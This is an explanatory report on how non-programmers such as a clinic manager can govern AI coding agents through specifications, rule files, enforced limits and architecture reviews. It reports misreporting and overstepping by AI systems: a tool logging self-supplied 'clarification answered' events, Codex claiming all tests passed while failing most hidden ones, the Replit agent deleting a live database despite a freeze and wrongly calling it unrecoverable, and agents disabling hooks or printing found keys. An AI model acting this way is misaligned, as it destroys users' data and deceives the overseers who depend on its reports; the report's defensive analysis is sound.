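Some tools fill the gaps in a short request automatically. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) studies one made for teachers, called Studio. It expands a teacher's description into a much longer specification, then plans and generates a learning app and runs automatic checks on it. The app needs a further review before anyone else can use it. The researchers traced six attempts from three accounts at a three-hour workshop in mid-2026. They do not report whether the teachers could program, though Studio requires no code.

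The expanded specifications were about 11,000 to 12,000 characters long, and the teachers' own words made up 2.0 to 7.5 percent of them. Studio added limits on what the app could store, accessibility requirements, loading and error messages, a ban on unsafe functions, and a rule that an administrator must review the app before distribution. Few teachers would have thought to ask for all of this. Specifying these requirements does not guarantee that the finished apps met them, and the researchers did not run the apps.

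The tool also changed what some of the apps were for. One teacher wanted a companion that would discuss originality, plagiarism and the use of AI with students. Studio classified the request as "retrieval practice" and produced a flashcard exercise, though its title still fit the original idea. Another teacher asked for a five-part activity in which the AI would question students' assumptions without giving them answers. The resulting app withheld answers, but it replaced the five parts with a generic sequence of hints and progress steps. Both apps scored 95 in an automatic check of their packaging and security, where the pass mark was 60, but the check did not test whether an app matched the request.

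The teacher using the third account tried four times to build a science revision app and got nothing usable. The stored messages mentioned labels such as "reflection journal" without explaining what the teacher should change in the description. Studio's records also contained events marked "clarification answered", but the tool had supplied those answers itself, almost immediately after submission. A governor reading the log could easily believe that someone had consulted the teacher.

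These cases suggest that a tool can supply requirements that nearly all apps share, but the teacher has to decide what students should learn, what the AI may and may not do for them, who judges their work, and what information comes back to her. She then has to check that the expansion preserved these decisions, which she can do by reading the plan and trying the app.

Teachers did not always write such decisions down. Participants also posted a separate set of 18 app ideas at the workshop. All 18 included the users and the app's function, and 16 included the problem to solve. Only 10 included what the teacher would control, and 9 included a risk or safeguard, although the workshop's outline had asked for both. Groups may have discussed these points without posting them. Still, teachers seem to describe an app's purpose and users easily but need prompting to describe its limits.

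The evidence is limited because four of the six attempts came from one account and some of the researchers had helped develop the tool. The study shows what can happen to a request, but not how often.

### What knowledge of the work can and cannot supply

The most optimistic view of the governor's role is that knowing the work matters more than knowing code. Much of the clinic specification supports this view. A receptionist knows that couples share email addresses and that a 15-year-old may want to see a doctor without a parent finding out. A programmer who had never worked in a clinic could easily miss both.

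*LearnAI* (2026), a report on a university program that helps people build software with AI, describes a nursing lecturer with no coding experience who at first found that the app builder Lovable did not "understand" her. She knew what her departmental newsletter needed but needed help expressing it. Tutors helped her turn her prompts into precise specifications, and by the second session she had put the newsletter online with a secure login for faculty. In *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), a study of novice programmers, a participant whose team was designing a safety app for LGBTQIA+ people said that ChatGPT did not grasp the social side of the problem.

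Technical knowledge seems to help even when nobody has to read code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students recreated or extended small sample apps by prompting an AI, without ever seeing the code. Success correlated moderately with scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with writing skill (0.29), and the first correlation remained significant after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. The students could explore the sample apps first, so they did not have to work out what a user would need. The experiment therefore cannot show whether computer science knowledge matters more or less than knowledge of the work the software supports.

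The harder limit is that people cannot specify a requirement they do not know exists. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher with plenty of experience using database applications but no background in software development, wrote most of a detailed specification for managing school trips. Her rules came from her job. For example, a class has between 10 and 27 students, and only students in that class can register for its trip. Her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical statements. One required "referential integrity", which prevents the database from holding, say, a registration for a trip that does not exist. A teacher would want that result but might not realize that anyone had to ask for it.

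The specification also described a single-user program for Microsoft Access, a desktop database. Google AI Studio built a web application in the same style, and the authors put it online so that several people could test it. A website needs a rule about who may log in and see the children's names and birth dates, but the specification contains none, since a file on one teacher's computer hardly needs one. As with the access check on the tent firm's cancel button, nothing looks wrong when the rule is missing.

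The app could get even a clear requirement wrong. The specification required a list of students who had not paid for a trip in time, but the app's query listed everyone who had registered. The two authors spent more than 24 working hours testing the app, which had taken about seven minutes to build.

Sometimes a person has not yet decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account. The colleague writes a risk analysis, and the manager can say only that this is not what was needed. After two more exchanges, they find that a short summary for a meeting is enough. Wording the first request better would not have helped, because the manager had not yet settled on what to ask for. Software clients similarly add requirements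 as the conversation goes on. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analyzed, on average about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later.

Trying an early version on staging can help the clinic manager decide what she wants. She may realize only when she sees the list that a patient with twenty physiotherapy sessions cannot find the next one. Trying the app is less likely to reveal a requirement she has never heard of. For instance, her rule that nobody can delete an appointment might conflict with a law on how long the clinic may keep patient data. An agent might raise this if she asks what her specification has missed. Mitsui's experiment had an encouraging result for such reviews, but an AI model had drafted the open decisions used in it, so they were all of a kind that a model can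 recognize.

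## Setting rules and limits the AI must keep to

The clinic manager's specification describes the finished app but not what the coding agent may do while building it, such as which commands it may run and which data it may open. Suppose she cares most that the agent never touches patient records. She can use a written rule, which is an instruction the agent reads and should follow, or get an enforced limit, which is a restriction in the surrounding system that holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.

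### One constraint in three forms

The easiest way to set a limit is to add a line to a rule file, a text document in the repository that tools such as Claude Code and Codex load at the start of every session. It is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The healthcare operator's rulebook served the same purpose. The manager can write "Never read, change or delete patient records" without anyone's help.

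The agent may overlook the rule or read it differently than she does. If she asks for a "preferred language" field, the agent has to change the patient table, and it may decide that this doesn't count as touching the records. A later request can also conflict with the rule. If she types "Find out why Mr. Ortiz can't see his appointment", the obvious first step is to look up his record.

An automated check is a small program that runs at a fixed moment and can stop the work. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, describes one kind, called a hook. The harness runs the hook at a set point in the agent's loop, for instance before every command, and the model does not control whether it runs. A hook could block any command that opens the patient database. The agent would then receive the hook's message instead of the result and could try again. Another kind examines finished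 code and can reject a change before it joins the main version.

A check catches only what its author anticipated. A hook that searches commands for the word "patients" will miss a script called "cleanup" that opens the patient database. If the agent can edit the hook's file, it can also switch the hook off, perhaps because it mistakes the hook for a broken tool that is delaying the task.

The strongest way to limit an agent is to withhold the permission it would need to break the rule. For example, the patient database can require a key that the agent doesn't have, while the agent works with invented patients in a staging environment. It then matters much less if the agent misreads the rule, because any attempt to open the database would fail.

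This protection usually fails because someone has left a key in an old settings file or filled staging with real records to make testing more realistic.

A permission also covers only the agent. The finished app has to read patient records to show appointments, so the agent's code, once released, has access that the agent never had. That code could show Luis's appointments to Ana without the agent breaking its rule. Preventing this takes controls on the app, such as row-level security, a set of database rules that decide who may read or change each record.

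### A rule file compared with a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written rules and an enforced limit side by side. Three coding agents worked on small programs that contained temptations. In one program, a service refused the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" was still available. In another, an expired key was stored next to a working key with far too much access. Most runs that involved the service had a gate in front of it, a simple filter without AI that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

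With the gate in place, agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rule file and twice with it. The gate blocked every forbidden request. In another 45 runs, the agents had no gate and were given a neutral text instead of the rules. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of these runs, and the service itself rejected them in three of the seven.

Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rule file without the gate at three of the four boundaries, so the experiment cannot show how well the file works alone. The file may have had some effect. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, and in the runs with it, that token never reached the service. But in one of the runs with the rule file, the same agent tried a more powerful key from a backup file, and only the gate stopped it.

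The study also had an unplanned leftover. Dhuri's setup had left keys for four AI companies' services where the agents could read them, and one agent printed all four while listing its settings.

The rule file was only 278 words, but two of its rules conflicted. One told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the other told them to add protection against processing the same request twice, which these tasks did not ask for. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex, added the protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri had not noticed the conflict when writing the file. A clinic manager who adds rules over several months could easily miss one too.

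### Whether agents follow rule files

The best evidence from real projects comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?* by Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026). They collected rule files for AI agents from 268 software projects and wrote scripts to check whether the agents' later changes complied. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4 percent in every relevant change, 37.3 percent in none, and the remaining 8.3 percent in some but not all.

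The percentages are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and in a sample of scripts the researchers checked by hand, about three in ten did not measure the instruction correctly. But the split remained when they counted only instructions with at least five relevant changes. So a manager who sees the agent follow ten of her rules can't assume that it will follow another.

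Fewer than half of the nearly 15,000 instructions the researchers started with would leave a visible trace in the project's files. An agent that reads a patient's record without changing anything also leaves no trace there. To find out whether the agent broke her most important rule, the manager would need the database's log of who opened which records.

Agents seem better at following rules to act than rules to hold back. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with policies on AI-written contributions. The agents sometimes obeyed rules to disclose AI use or verify their work, but without prompting, none obeyed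 a rule to refuse the task or hand it to a human.

One reason is that the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. However, no agent handed over the task even when the researchers reminded it of the rule or quoted it, though each agent had only nine or ten valid runs. The policies covered who may contribute to a project, and newer models may do better. Still, a rule like "never touch patient records" also requires the AI to hold back, so the result is a reason not to rely on the written rule.

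Rule files do not seem to make agents more capable. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, files written by a project's developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be chance, and the agents' work cost up to 19 percent more. AI-generated files lowered the share slightly. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on real tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3 percent without a rule file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex went from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had mostly made engineering mistakes that no information in the file would have prevented.

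The files can still change how an agent works. In one of Khatri's projects, the rule file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt on average, down from 3.7. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only specific instructions that the agent could not find elsewhere in the project. The clinic's file would then contain the privacy rules and perhaps how the manager prefers to hear about problems, but no long description of the app.

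### What happens as rules multiply

Rule files tend to grow because people add a line after every mishap and rarely delete old ones. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) cites a survey of 1,867 repositories in which the files more than doubled in size over their lifetime.

Long lists of rules reduce compliance in most tests. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 simple instructions to include certain words. The strongest models held steady at first and then declined sharply. With 500 instructions, even the best model followed fewer than 70 percent. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that compliance fell from the first added rules up to 128.

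*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real coding work by giving 12 models realistic tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72 to 86 percent of the rules that applied, and 66 to 79 percent of those that went against their default behavior. The lower range is more relevant to a governor, who has little need for a rule about something the agent does by default.

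An agent that usually keeps each rule can still often break at least one. If it keeps each of ten rules 95 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, it keeps all ten in about 60 percent of tasks (0.95¹⁰). With thirty rules, that falls to 21 percent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures were nearly independent. Once a task had seven constraints, the best of 15 models met all of them less than half the time. But the tasks were writing exercises with artificial constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, and most coding rules are probably easier to keep.

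By contrast, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found that compliance did not detectably change when the file was lengthened from 25 to 500 lines or when the rule was moved within it. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule that every function (a small named block of code) must begin with a particular comment. The odds of compliance did tend to fall during a session, by about 5.6 percent for each further function the agent wrote. McMillan tested a single, very easy rule, so the result may not carry over to a file where many rules apply at once. Liu and colleagues found that adding even irrelevant rules from real files lowered compliance.

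Keeping the file short therefore seems sensible, but the manager should be careful about what she deletes. Liu and colleagues prove that removing the rules an agent ignores can remove the helpful ones, because how often an agent follows a rule doesn't indicate how useful the rule is. If the agent keeps ignoring the line about patient records, she has reason to replace it with an enforced limit.

### Four mechanisms, and which a non-programmer can write

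*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) offers a way to decide how much control a task needs. Farrag observes that an AI can produce different code from identical prompts and may break conventions that nobody wrote down, and proposes four mechanisms, each more restrictive than the last. The table applies them to the clinic.

| Mechanism | At the clinic | What the manager can do alone |
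|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | Someone examines the finished code for improper access to patient records | Try the app, but not read the code |
| Plain-language specification | The one-page description of the app | Write all of it |
| Executable contract | A test that logs in as Ana and fails if Luis's appointment appears | Choose the case and the expected result |
| Standing principles | "Only the patient, a confirmed parent and clinic staff may see an appointment", applied to every future task | Write the principle, but not make it binding |

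An executable contract is a specification that a machine can check. Some are partly readable. In the Gherkin format, the test could begin "Given that Ana and Luis share an email address, when Ana logs in, then she sees only March 3." The manager can approve this sentence, but more code has to turn each part of it into actions, and she can't tell whether that code logs in as Ana. Farrag allows an AI agent to write the contract, so the manager doesn't have to, but she still can't confirm that it tests the right thing.

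Farrag calls the standing principles "constitutional governance" and recommends them for work on logins, payments or personal data. Reviewing the AI's work afterwards is enough only for small, isolated tasks where a mistake would be cosmetic. Almost every feature of the clinic app involves personal data, so the manager needs constitutional governance, the most demanding mechanism, from the first day.

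Ranking this mechanism as the most restrictive is only partly right. In Spec Kit, the GitHub toolkit that Farrag uses as an example, the principles are a document that accompanies requests to the AI, so they have the same weaknesses as any other file of written rules. Farrag does want the principles for releases, such as human approval before anything goes live, to be "executable constraints", which somebody has to build.

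Farrag also had three teams work as usual for two months, then use Spec Kit for two months. Late urgent fixes fell from 3–5 to 1–2 per sprint (a short work cycle), and reversed releases from 2–4 to 0–1 per month. Writing the specification and plan took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. The trial had no comparison group, and the AI models may have improved in the meantime. All 14 participants were engineers with at least three years' experience, so the trial provides no evidence about people who cannot program.

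### Dividing authority between people, agents and checks

*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) goes further in specifying who may decide what, proposing a system with four actors. A human architect decides the main boundaries between parts of the software, what each part must provide to the others, and the rules that apply throughout. A planning agent proposes designs, and a coding agent builds one part at a time, with access only to the information that part needs. The fourth actor, the engine, is an ordinary program that compares code with specifications and blocks changes that don't match, but makes no design decisions.

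Grabowski's principle is that authority should depend on how much a change can affect and how easily someone can undo it. A change to a rule that applies everywhere needs human approval first. A modest addition can go ahead and a person can review it later, while an internal rewrite needs no human review. The clinic manager could apply this without knowing how to code. She would approve any change to who can see appointments before it is made, review a new reminder feature when she has time, and let the AI tidy the code that sorts the list without telling her.

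The engine's checks are mostly structural. It blocks code that belongs to no specification, or code that uses another part of the system without declaring it. But if a specification requires a behavior that no test covers, the engine only issues a warning. An internal rewrite could start showing Luis's appointments to Ana without changing any declared connection, and unless a test covered that case, it could go live without human review. Grabowski's claim that the design turns drift between specification and code into "a structural impossibility" is therefore too strong.

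### The Replit deletion

The best-known failure of a written rule happened in July 2025 on Replit, a browser-based app builder. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app there and posting about it on X. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

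Lemkin also posted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model generates such explanations after the event, so they are poor evidence of what caused its behavior. The deletion was possible because the agent could access the production database, and delete its data, while still developing the app. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Lemkin complained that the platform gave him no way to enforce one.

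Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases. It also announced work on staging environments and on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing code. Masad said users could already restore a whole project from backups with one click.

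Separating the databases was the most important change because it also protects users who have never thought about the problem. The planning mode gives users something closer to an enforceable freeze. Neither helps if the owner later gives the agent access to the live data, for instance to investigate an urgent fault.

### Release approval and reversal

Release approval can also be a written rule, which an agent may skip, as the exam-grading assistant skipped its review step. It becomes an enforced limit if the hosting service accepts releases only from the manager's account and the agent has no access to that account. This limit can easily fail in practice, because an agent working in her browser while she is logged in may be able to make a release from her account.

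Restoring the previous code is enough to reverse a release only if the structure of the data hasn't changed. Suppose a new version splits each patient's name into a first name and a surname and deletes the old field. The previous version will look for the old field and fail, so the manager would also have to restore the database from a backup, losing every appointment entered since that backup was made. Before approving such a release, she can ask the agent to reverse it on staging while she watches.

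Backups need their own limits, because an agent with permissions over both the database and its backups could destroy both with one mistaken command. Lemkin's case also shows that a governor can't rely solely on what the agent says about whether recovery is possible. She should know where the restore button is and have tried it on staging before she needs it.

### Seven applications at Emerson College

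Emerson College in Boston has combined written guidance with a controlled environment. Basgen and Frain (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Production*, report that the college began building software with Claude in the fall of 2025 and now has seven applications in production. One, GRID, brings together floor plans, leases and utility data for campus buildings. Another connects more than twenty systems so that student help desk workers can handle account problems that used to require senior staff. The college says this second application saved $52,754 in vendor costs in its first few months of use.

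Each project starts with a document that sets out what the system is, what it isn't, whom it serves and what would count as success. Basgen and Frain call this the "doctrine", and every later conversation with the AI is based on it. They also record major design decisions and feed them back to the AI so that it doesn't contradict them. The doctrine serves as a written rule, mainly to keep the project from changing direction every time somebody starts a new session.

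The applications also share a development environment, which provides login, logging, version control (a record of every change to the code) and standard instructions for the AI. The logs record what happened, so nobody has to rely on memory. All the projects follow the same conventions, so a second builder can quickly find their way around an unfamiliar one.

Basgen and Frain say they run code they have not read. They assumed the code was flawed, restricted what it could do, and had someone who knew the operation test it thoroughly and repeatedly. They also report that the AI is bad at removing code it has replaced, so the old code stays until somebody deletes it.

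The builders have more IT experience than typical non-programmers. *How AI Coding Changes IT* (2026), the announcement of their conference talk, describes them as "two non-developers" who built the facilities and account systems in a few months with about $1,000 in AI subscriptions. But Frain, who studied filmmaking, has spent his career in Emerson College's IT department, according to his staff profile, *Francis Frain*. He has run the college's servers, networks and backups since 2013 and its information security since 2019. Basgen is a vice president who oversees IT, facilities and other departments, according to *Brian Basgen*, a profile from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education.

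Neither profile mentions programming, but Frain would know what a login system must prevent and which actions are worth logging, and the two had authority over the systems their applications connect to. The clinic manager has neither that knowledge nor that authority. Emerson's case is good evidence that people who don't write code can get useful software into production when they already know how to run computer systems safely. The account comes from the builders themselves, though, and includes no figures on faults or security incidents.

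### Who builds the limit

A clinic manager can decide that an AI agent must never access patient records, and she can write that rule better than a programmer who doesn't know what counts as a patient record at her clinic. However, she usually needs someone else to enforce it.

A platform is the most convenient option because its engineers build the limit once for all customers. But customers get only the limits the platform offers, and Lemkin discovered what was missing when he lost his data. An expert can build a limit that fits the clinic, and may need only a few hours to separate the databases and set up the accounts. But each new service or key can weaken this setup, so the expert would have to come back from time to time.

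The remaining option is to have the agent build the limit. It can probably write a hook or set up a restricted database account within minutes, and for a non-programmer without a budget this is better than relying on a rule file alone. But an agent that can create a restriction can usually remove it. The professor who built the accessibility system used agents to turn failures into automatic controls, but he could judge whether a control did what he intended.

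The manager can at least make the arrangement harder to undo. After the agent has set up the restricted account, she can change the administrator password herself and keep it somewhere the agent can't read. She can then add a fictional patient to the live system and ask the agent to find that patient's appointment. If the agent returns it, the limit has failed, but the test hasn't exposed any real patient's data. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the agent may still have access and simply be following the written rule. To find out, she could check the hosting service's list of accounts and permissions, or pay someone for an hour to read it with her.

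## Judging architectural choices without reading code

The restricted database account limits what the coding agent can open while it works. After release, the clinic app's architecture determines what the app can open. Architecture means the design choices that are hard to change later, including where the app keeps its data, which of its parts may read or change that data, and how it recognizes a patient. The layout of the appointment list is not architecture, because the agent can redo it in an afternoon without changing anyone's records.

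Agents make architectural choices whether or not anyone asks them to. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement, with no record of why they were chosen. They had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The smallest version had 141 lines of code and stored its data in a plain file. The largest had 827 lines and its own database, although the published summary of its prompt doesn't mention one. They present this as an illustration, not proof, and the longer prompts also asked for more features.

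The agent may also leave out a boundary that nobody mentioned. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two vibe-coded systems, found that the code reflected the amount of architectural detail in the prompts. The developers had to check and enforce the separation between customers' data themselves.

### Why these choices resist correction

Architecture used to be hard to change partly because rewriting code was expensive. Software developer Chad Fowler argues in his essay *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026) that AI is removing this cost and leaving the choices that the system's meaning depends on. To find them, he suggests asking, "If I regenerated the system tomorrow and this changed, would I care?"

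The clinic manager can apply this test without reading code. She wouldn't mind if the agent rebuilt the app overnight with a different calendar component, but she would mind if the new version let the billing page read doctors' notes. As Fowler acknowledges, though, she can only use the test to find things she already knows she cares about.

Stored data is another obstacle, as it is when reversing a release. Suppose the first version merges Ana's and Luis's appointments into one record. Two years later, the record doesn't show which appointments were whose, and someone would have to work that out from other files, if those exist.

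A poor design can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) compared systems that agents had built with and without a description of the intended architecture. An AI judge gave the guided version 8.42 out of 10 and the unguided one 5.08, though part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, which rewards code for following the description. The unguided system worked fully, so trying out its features would not have revealed the difference.

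Agents don't necessarily design worse than people. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found no change in the number of common architectural faults after Java projects adopted agents. But those projects presumably had programmers who could object to a bad design.

### Browser or server: one choice for the clinic app

When Ana opens the app, her browser has to get her appointments from the clinic's database. The agent could propose two ways to do this.

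The browser could send its request straight to the database service. *Data REST API*, a page from Supabase, which hosts databases for web apps, describes a direct connection that the service generates automatically so that customers can build quickly. The clinic then needs no server of its own. The service checks that the request comes from Ana and uses row-level security to limit which appointments she can read.

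Alternatively, the browser could send requests to a server, a program the clinic controls, and the database would reject requests sent directly from browsers. The server checks who the user is and what they may see, fetches the data, and sends back only the permitted part.

A check in the page itself would not be enough, because the page's code runs on the visitor's own computer, where a skilled visitor can read it and send requests that the page would never send. Hiding Luis's appointments on Ana's screen doesn't protect them if the database would still send them to her.

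| | Browser queries the database | Server checks each request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Less to build, and no separate server to run | One more part to build, host and update, and more work for each new screen |
| If someone forgets a rule | Strangers may be able to read a whole table | Strangers may be able to read whatever that one request returns |
| If something stops working | Patients lose access when the database service is down | Patients lose access when either the server or the database is down |
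| Changing to the other design | The agent has to redo every screen that reads data, then close the direct connection | Every table needs its own access rules first |

An agent could probably make either change within days, but redesigning the system cannot undo the exposure of records that strangers have already copied. The manager should therefore give the second row more weight than the last.

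The direct design can be safe. Supabase's *Securing your data* recommends it for apps of this kind if row-level security is on and the rules grant no more access than necessary. But someone has to remember this for every table. Until recently, browsers could reach any new table in the standard part of a Supabase database as soon as it existed, unless row-level security blocked them. In April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that someone would have to open each new table deliberately. It explained that a human used to review each change, but agents now create many tables that no one checks. The company planned to extend the new default to existing projects on October 30, but tables that were already open would stay open.

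Row-level security also controls access to whole rows. Suppose receptionists type private notes into appointment records, and one child's record includes "possible neglect, doctor to follow up". A rule that lets the mother read her child's appointment also lets her read the note, even if the page never displays it. Supabase can also restrict access to individual columns, but someone has to think of using that feature. Alternatively, a server can send her only the date, time and place.

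The server often holds a secret key that bypasses row-level security. When it does, the database won't catch an access check that the agent left out of the server's code. A careful design applies row-level security to the server's requests too.

The server is probably the better choice for this clinic because of the private notes. For a sports club that publishes its match calendar, the direct connection would be simpler and just as good. The manager can follow this reasoning without knowing how either design works in code, but only because someone has told her about the notes problem.

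### Plans, diagrams and decision records

Before the agent builds anything, the manager can ask for documents she can read. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper that defends replacing human code review with agents, argues that design documents, decision records and dedicated reviews protect architecture better than inspecting each code change. It also says that reviewers of code changes mostly comment on surface defects and style. If that is right, a manager who can't read code is at less of a disadvantage in judging architecture than one might expect.

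A plan lists the agent's intended changes in order, but the decision about whether code runs in the browser or on the server may take up only half a sentence in several pages.

A diagram shows the parts of the system as boxes and the connections between them as arrows. *Supabase foundations*, a developer's guide, suggests drawing the path of a request on paper and marking where the system checks who someone is and where it checks what they may see. The manager can find the box with the patient records and ask about every arrow that reaches it. An arrow from an email company she has never heard of, for example, would be worth discussing.

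A decision record covers one choice, with the alternatives and the expected consequences. The clinic's might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Browsers never reach the database. A server checks every request. |
| Reason | Appointment records contain staff notes that patients and parents must not read. |
| Rejected alternative | Direct access with row-level security. It is quicker to build, but every table and private field would need its own rule. |
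| Consequences | Higher running costs. New screens take longer. If the server fails, patients have to phone. |
| Reconsider if | The clinic moves the notes to a separate system. |

Professionals already use AI to write such records. In a focus group reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), several experienced architects described this as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. Agents can also use the records in later sessions, as at Emerson College.

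The manager can write down her decisions in ordinary prose rather than technical notation. With the strongest models in Canedo's experiment, prose worked about as well as formal descriptions of the same architecture, but weaker models did worse with prose.

But an outdated record can do harm. The Phoenix Architecture describes research in which agents tended to follow a written standard over the existing code when the two conflicted, even if the standard prescribed the worse solution. The entry on when to reconsider a decision prompts the manager to reopen it before an agent follows outdated guidance.

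### Documents that agents draft and people sign

*A-SAW* describes how a large software company organized this kind of review. An agent drafts the design document from a model of the existing system, a catalog of its parts, a template, and a folder of material about the new feature. For each decision, the agent must name at least one alternative and give the reason for rejecting it. Where it lacks information, it must write "TODO" instead of something plausible. An automated check looks for parts in the document that are missing from the catalog.

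Two named people must then sign the document. The architect responsible for it checks the diagrams and the reasoning, and a chief architect or the system's owner checks whether the design fits the rest of the system.

The workflow made documents more complete and consistent. When agents regenerated 13 existing documents, the median score rose from 67 to 89 percent. The scores came from an AI model in the same family as the one that wrote the drafts, and they didn't measure design quality.

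Thirteen architects and engineers also tried the workflow, each generating and reviewing a draft in about 30 minutes. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who noticed no errors lacked both time and knowledge of the feature. One participant warned that people may skip the review because the document looks so professional. Another felt no ownership of the result, saying "I just clicked and asked the question".

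The clinic manager could copy much of this procedure, including the rejected alternatives and the visible gaps. She knows the feature better than some of these reviewers did, but she cannot tell whether an arrow between two parts of the software is correct. If she signs as author and as the system's owner, the second signature adds no check.

### How well people judge explanations of technical work

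Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether people without technical training can find flaws in a plain-language account of what an AI has done. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales and business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each participant assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. Participants saw no code, only explanations of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code.

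The conditions encouraged participants to be suspicious of the AI. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants first had to restate the AI's methods in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

Participants found many valid flaws between them, and 72.2 percent of these involved technical content. But many of the flaws were each noticed by only one person, and participants caught none of them consistently. All ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. For example, when the AI looked for ways to maximize sales, it considered only levels of spending and other factors that the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than before is an obvious idea that requires no technical knowledge.

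People were better at noticing errors than omissions. Nobody named the other factors the AI should have included when predicting sales. Most also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a factor marketing professionals know well.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave new analyses to 18 people with similar backgrounds. They divided every explanation into clear steps, and for half of each person's tasks they added two alternatives to each step. One task asked how sales would change if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this. In the second, 8 of the 9 people who saw only the steps noticed, but only 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives did.

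People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but on three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. The groups were too small to establish how much either format helps. Two participants found the alternatives too technical, and many were statistical methods that a marketing manager would have no reason to know. A decision record that rejects "server-side rendering with edge middleware" could have the same problem, whereas the clinic manager can weigh a consequence such as "patients have to phone if the server fails."

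The analyses came from Llama 3.1 70B, an old model, so the study is informative about human judgment but not about how often today's AI makes mistakes. It also tested data analysis, which a company can rerun if it is flawed, whereas the clinic may have to live with a flawed architecture. People still seem likely to overlook omissions in architecture, such as the missing protection for the receptionists' notes.

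### Making one decision at a time

If people approve long explanations too easily, a tool could ask them about one decision at a time. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues built such a tool, called Aporia (*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, 2026). The user states a goal, and an agent responds with yes-or-no questions, each with arguments for both answers. Aporia saves the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank. It writes tests for each decision, and another agent builds the feature and runs those tests.

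The researchers had 14 people add features to a website for managing academic conferences, using both Aporia and Claude Code with the same model. One task was to decide who could see a submitted paper, its authors and its reviews, which resembles deciding who can see an appointment. Afterwards, without access to the code or the website, participants described the rules they believed they had implemented.

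When participants used Claude Code, 12.1 percent of the rules they described conflicted with what the software did, compared with 4.7 percent when they used Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the software let those users open the paper itself. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said its questions raised points they hadn't considered.

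All 14 participants could program, and each task lasted only 25 minutes. A non-programmer might benefit even more from the questions, or might be less able to tell a good one from a pointless one. Even one of these programmers admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Most did not always look at the tests, so the readable list was more useful to many of them.

Aporia also handles only decisions about behavior that a test can check. It suits "Should a parent see the staff notes?" better than "Should the browser query the database directly?", because either answer to the second question can show Ana the same page. The tool also can't guarantee that it asks about everything important, which Kasibatla and colleagues describe as an open problem.

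### Can a governor review architecture by its consequences?

In the browser-or-server example, if the manager has an accurate comparison of the two designs, she can decide whether protecting the notes is worth a slower, more expensive app. She is better placed to decide this than an engineer who has never worked at the clinic. This supports, up to a point, the idea that she can leave the technology to the agent and judge only what each design would mean for the clinic.

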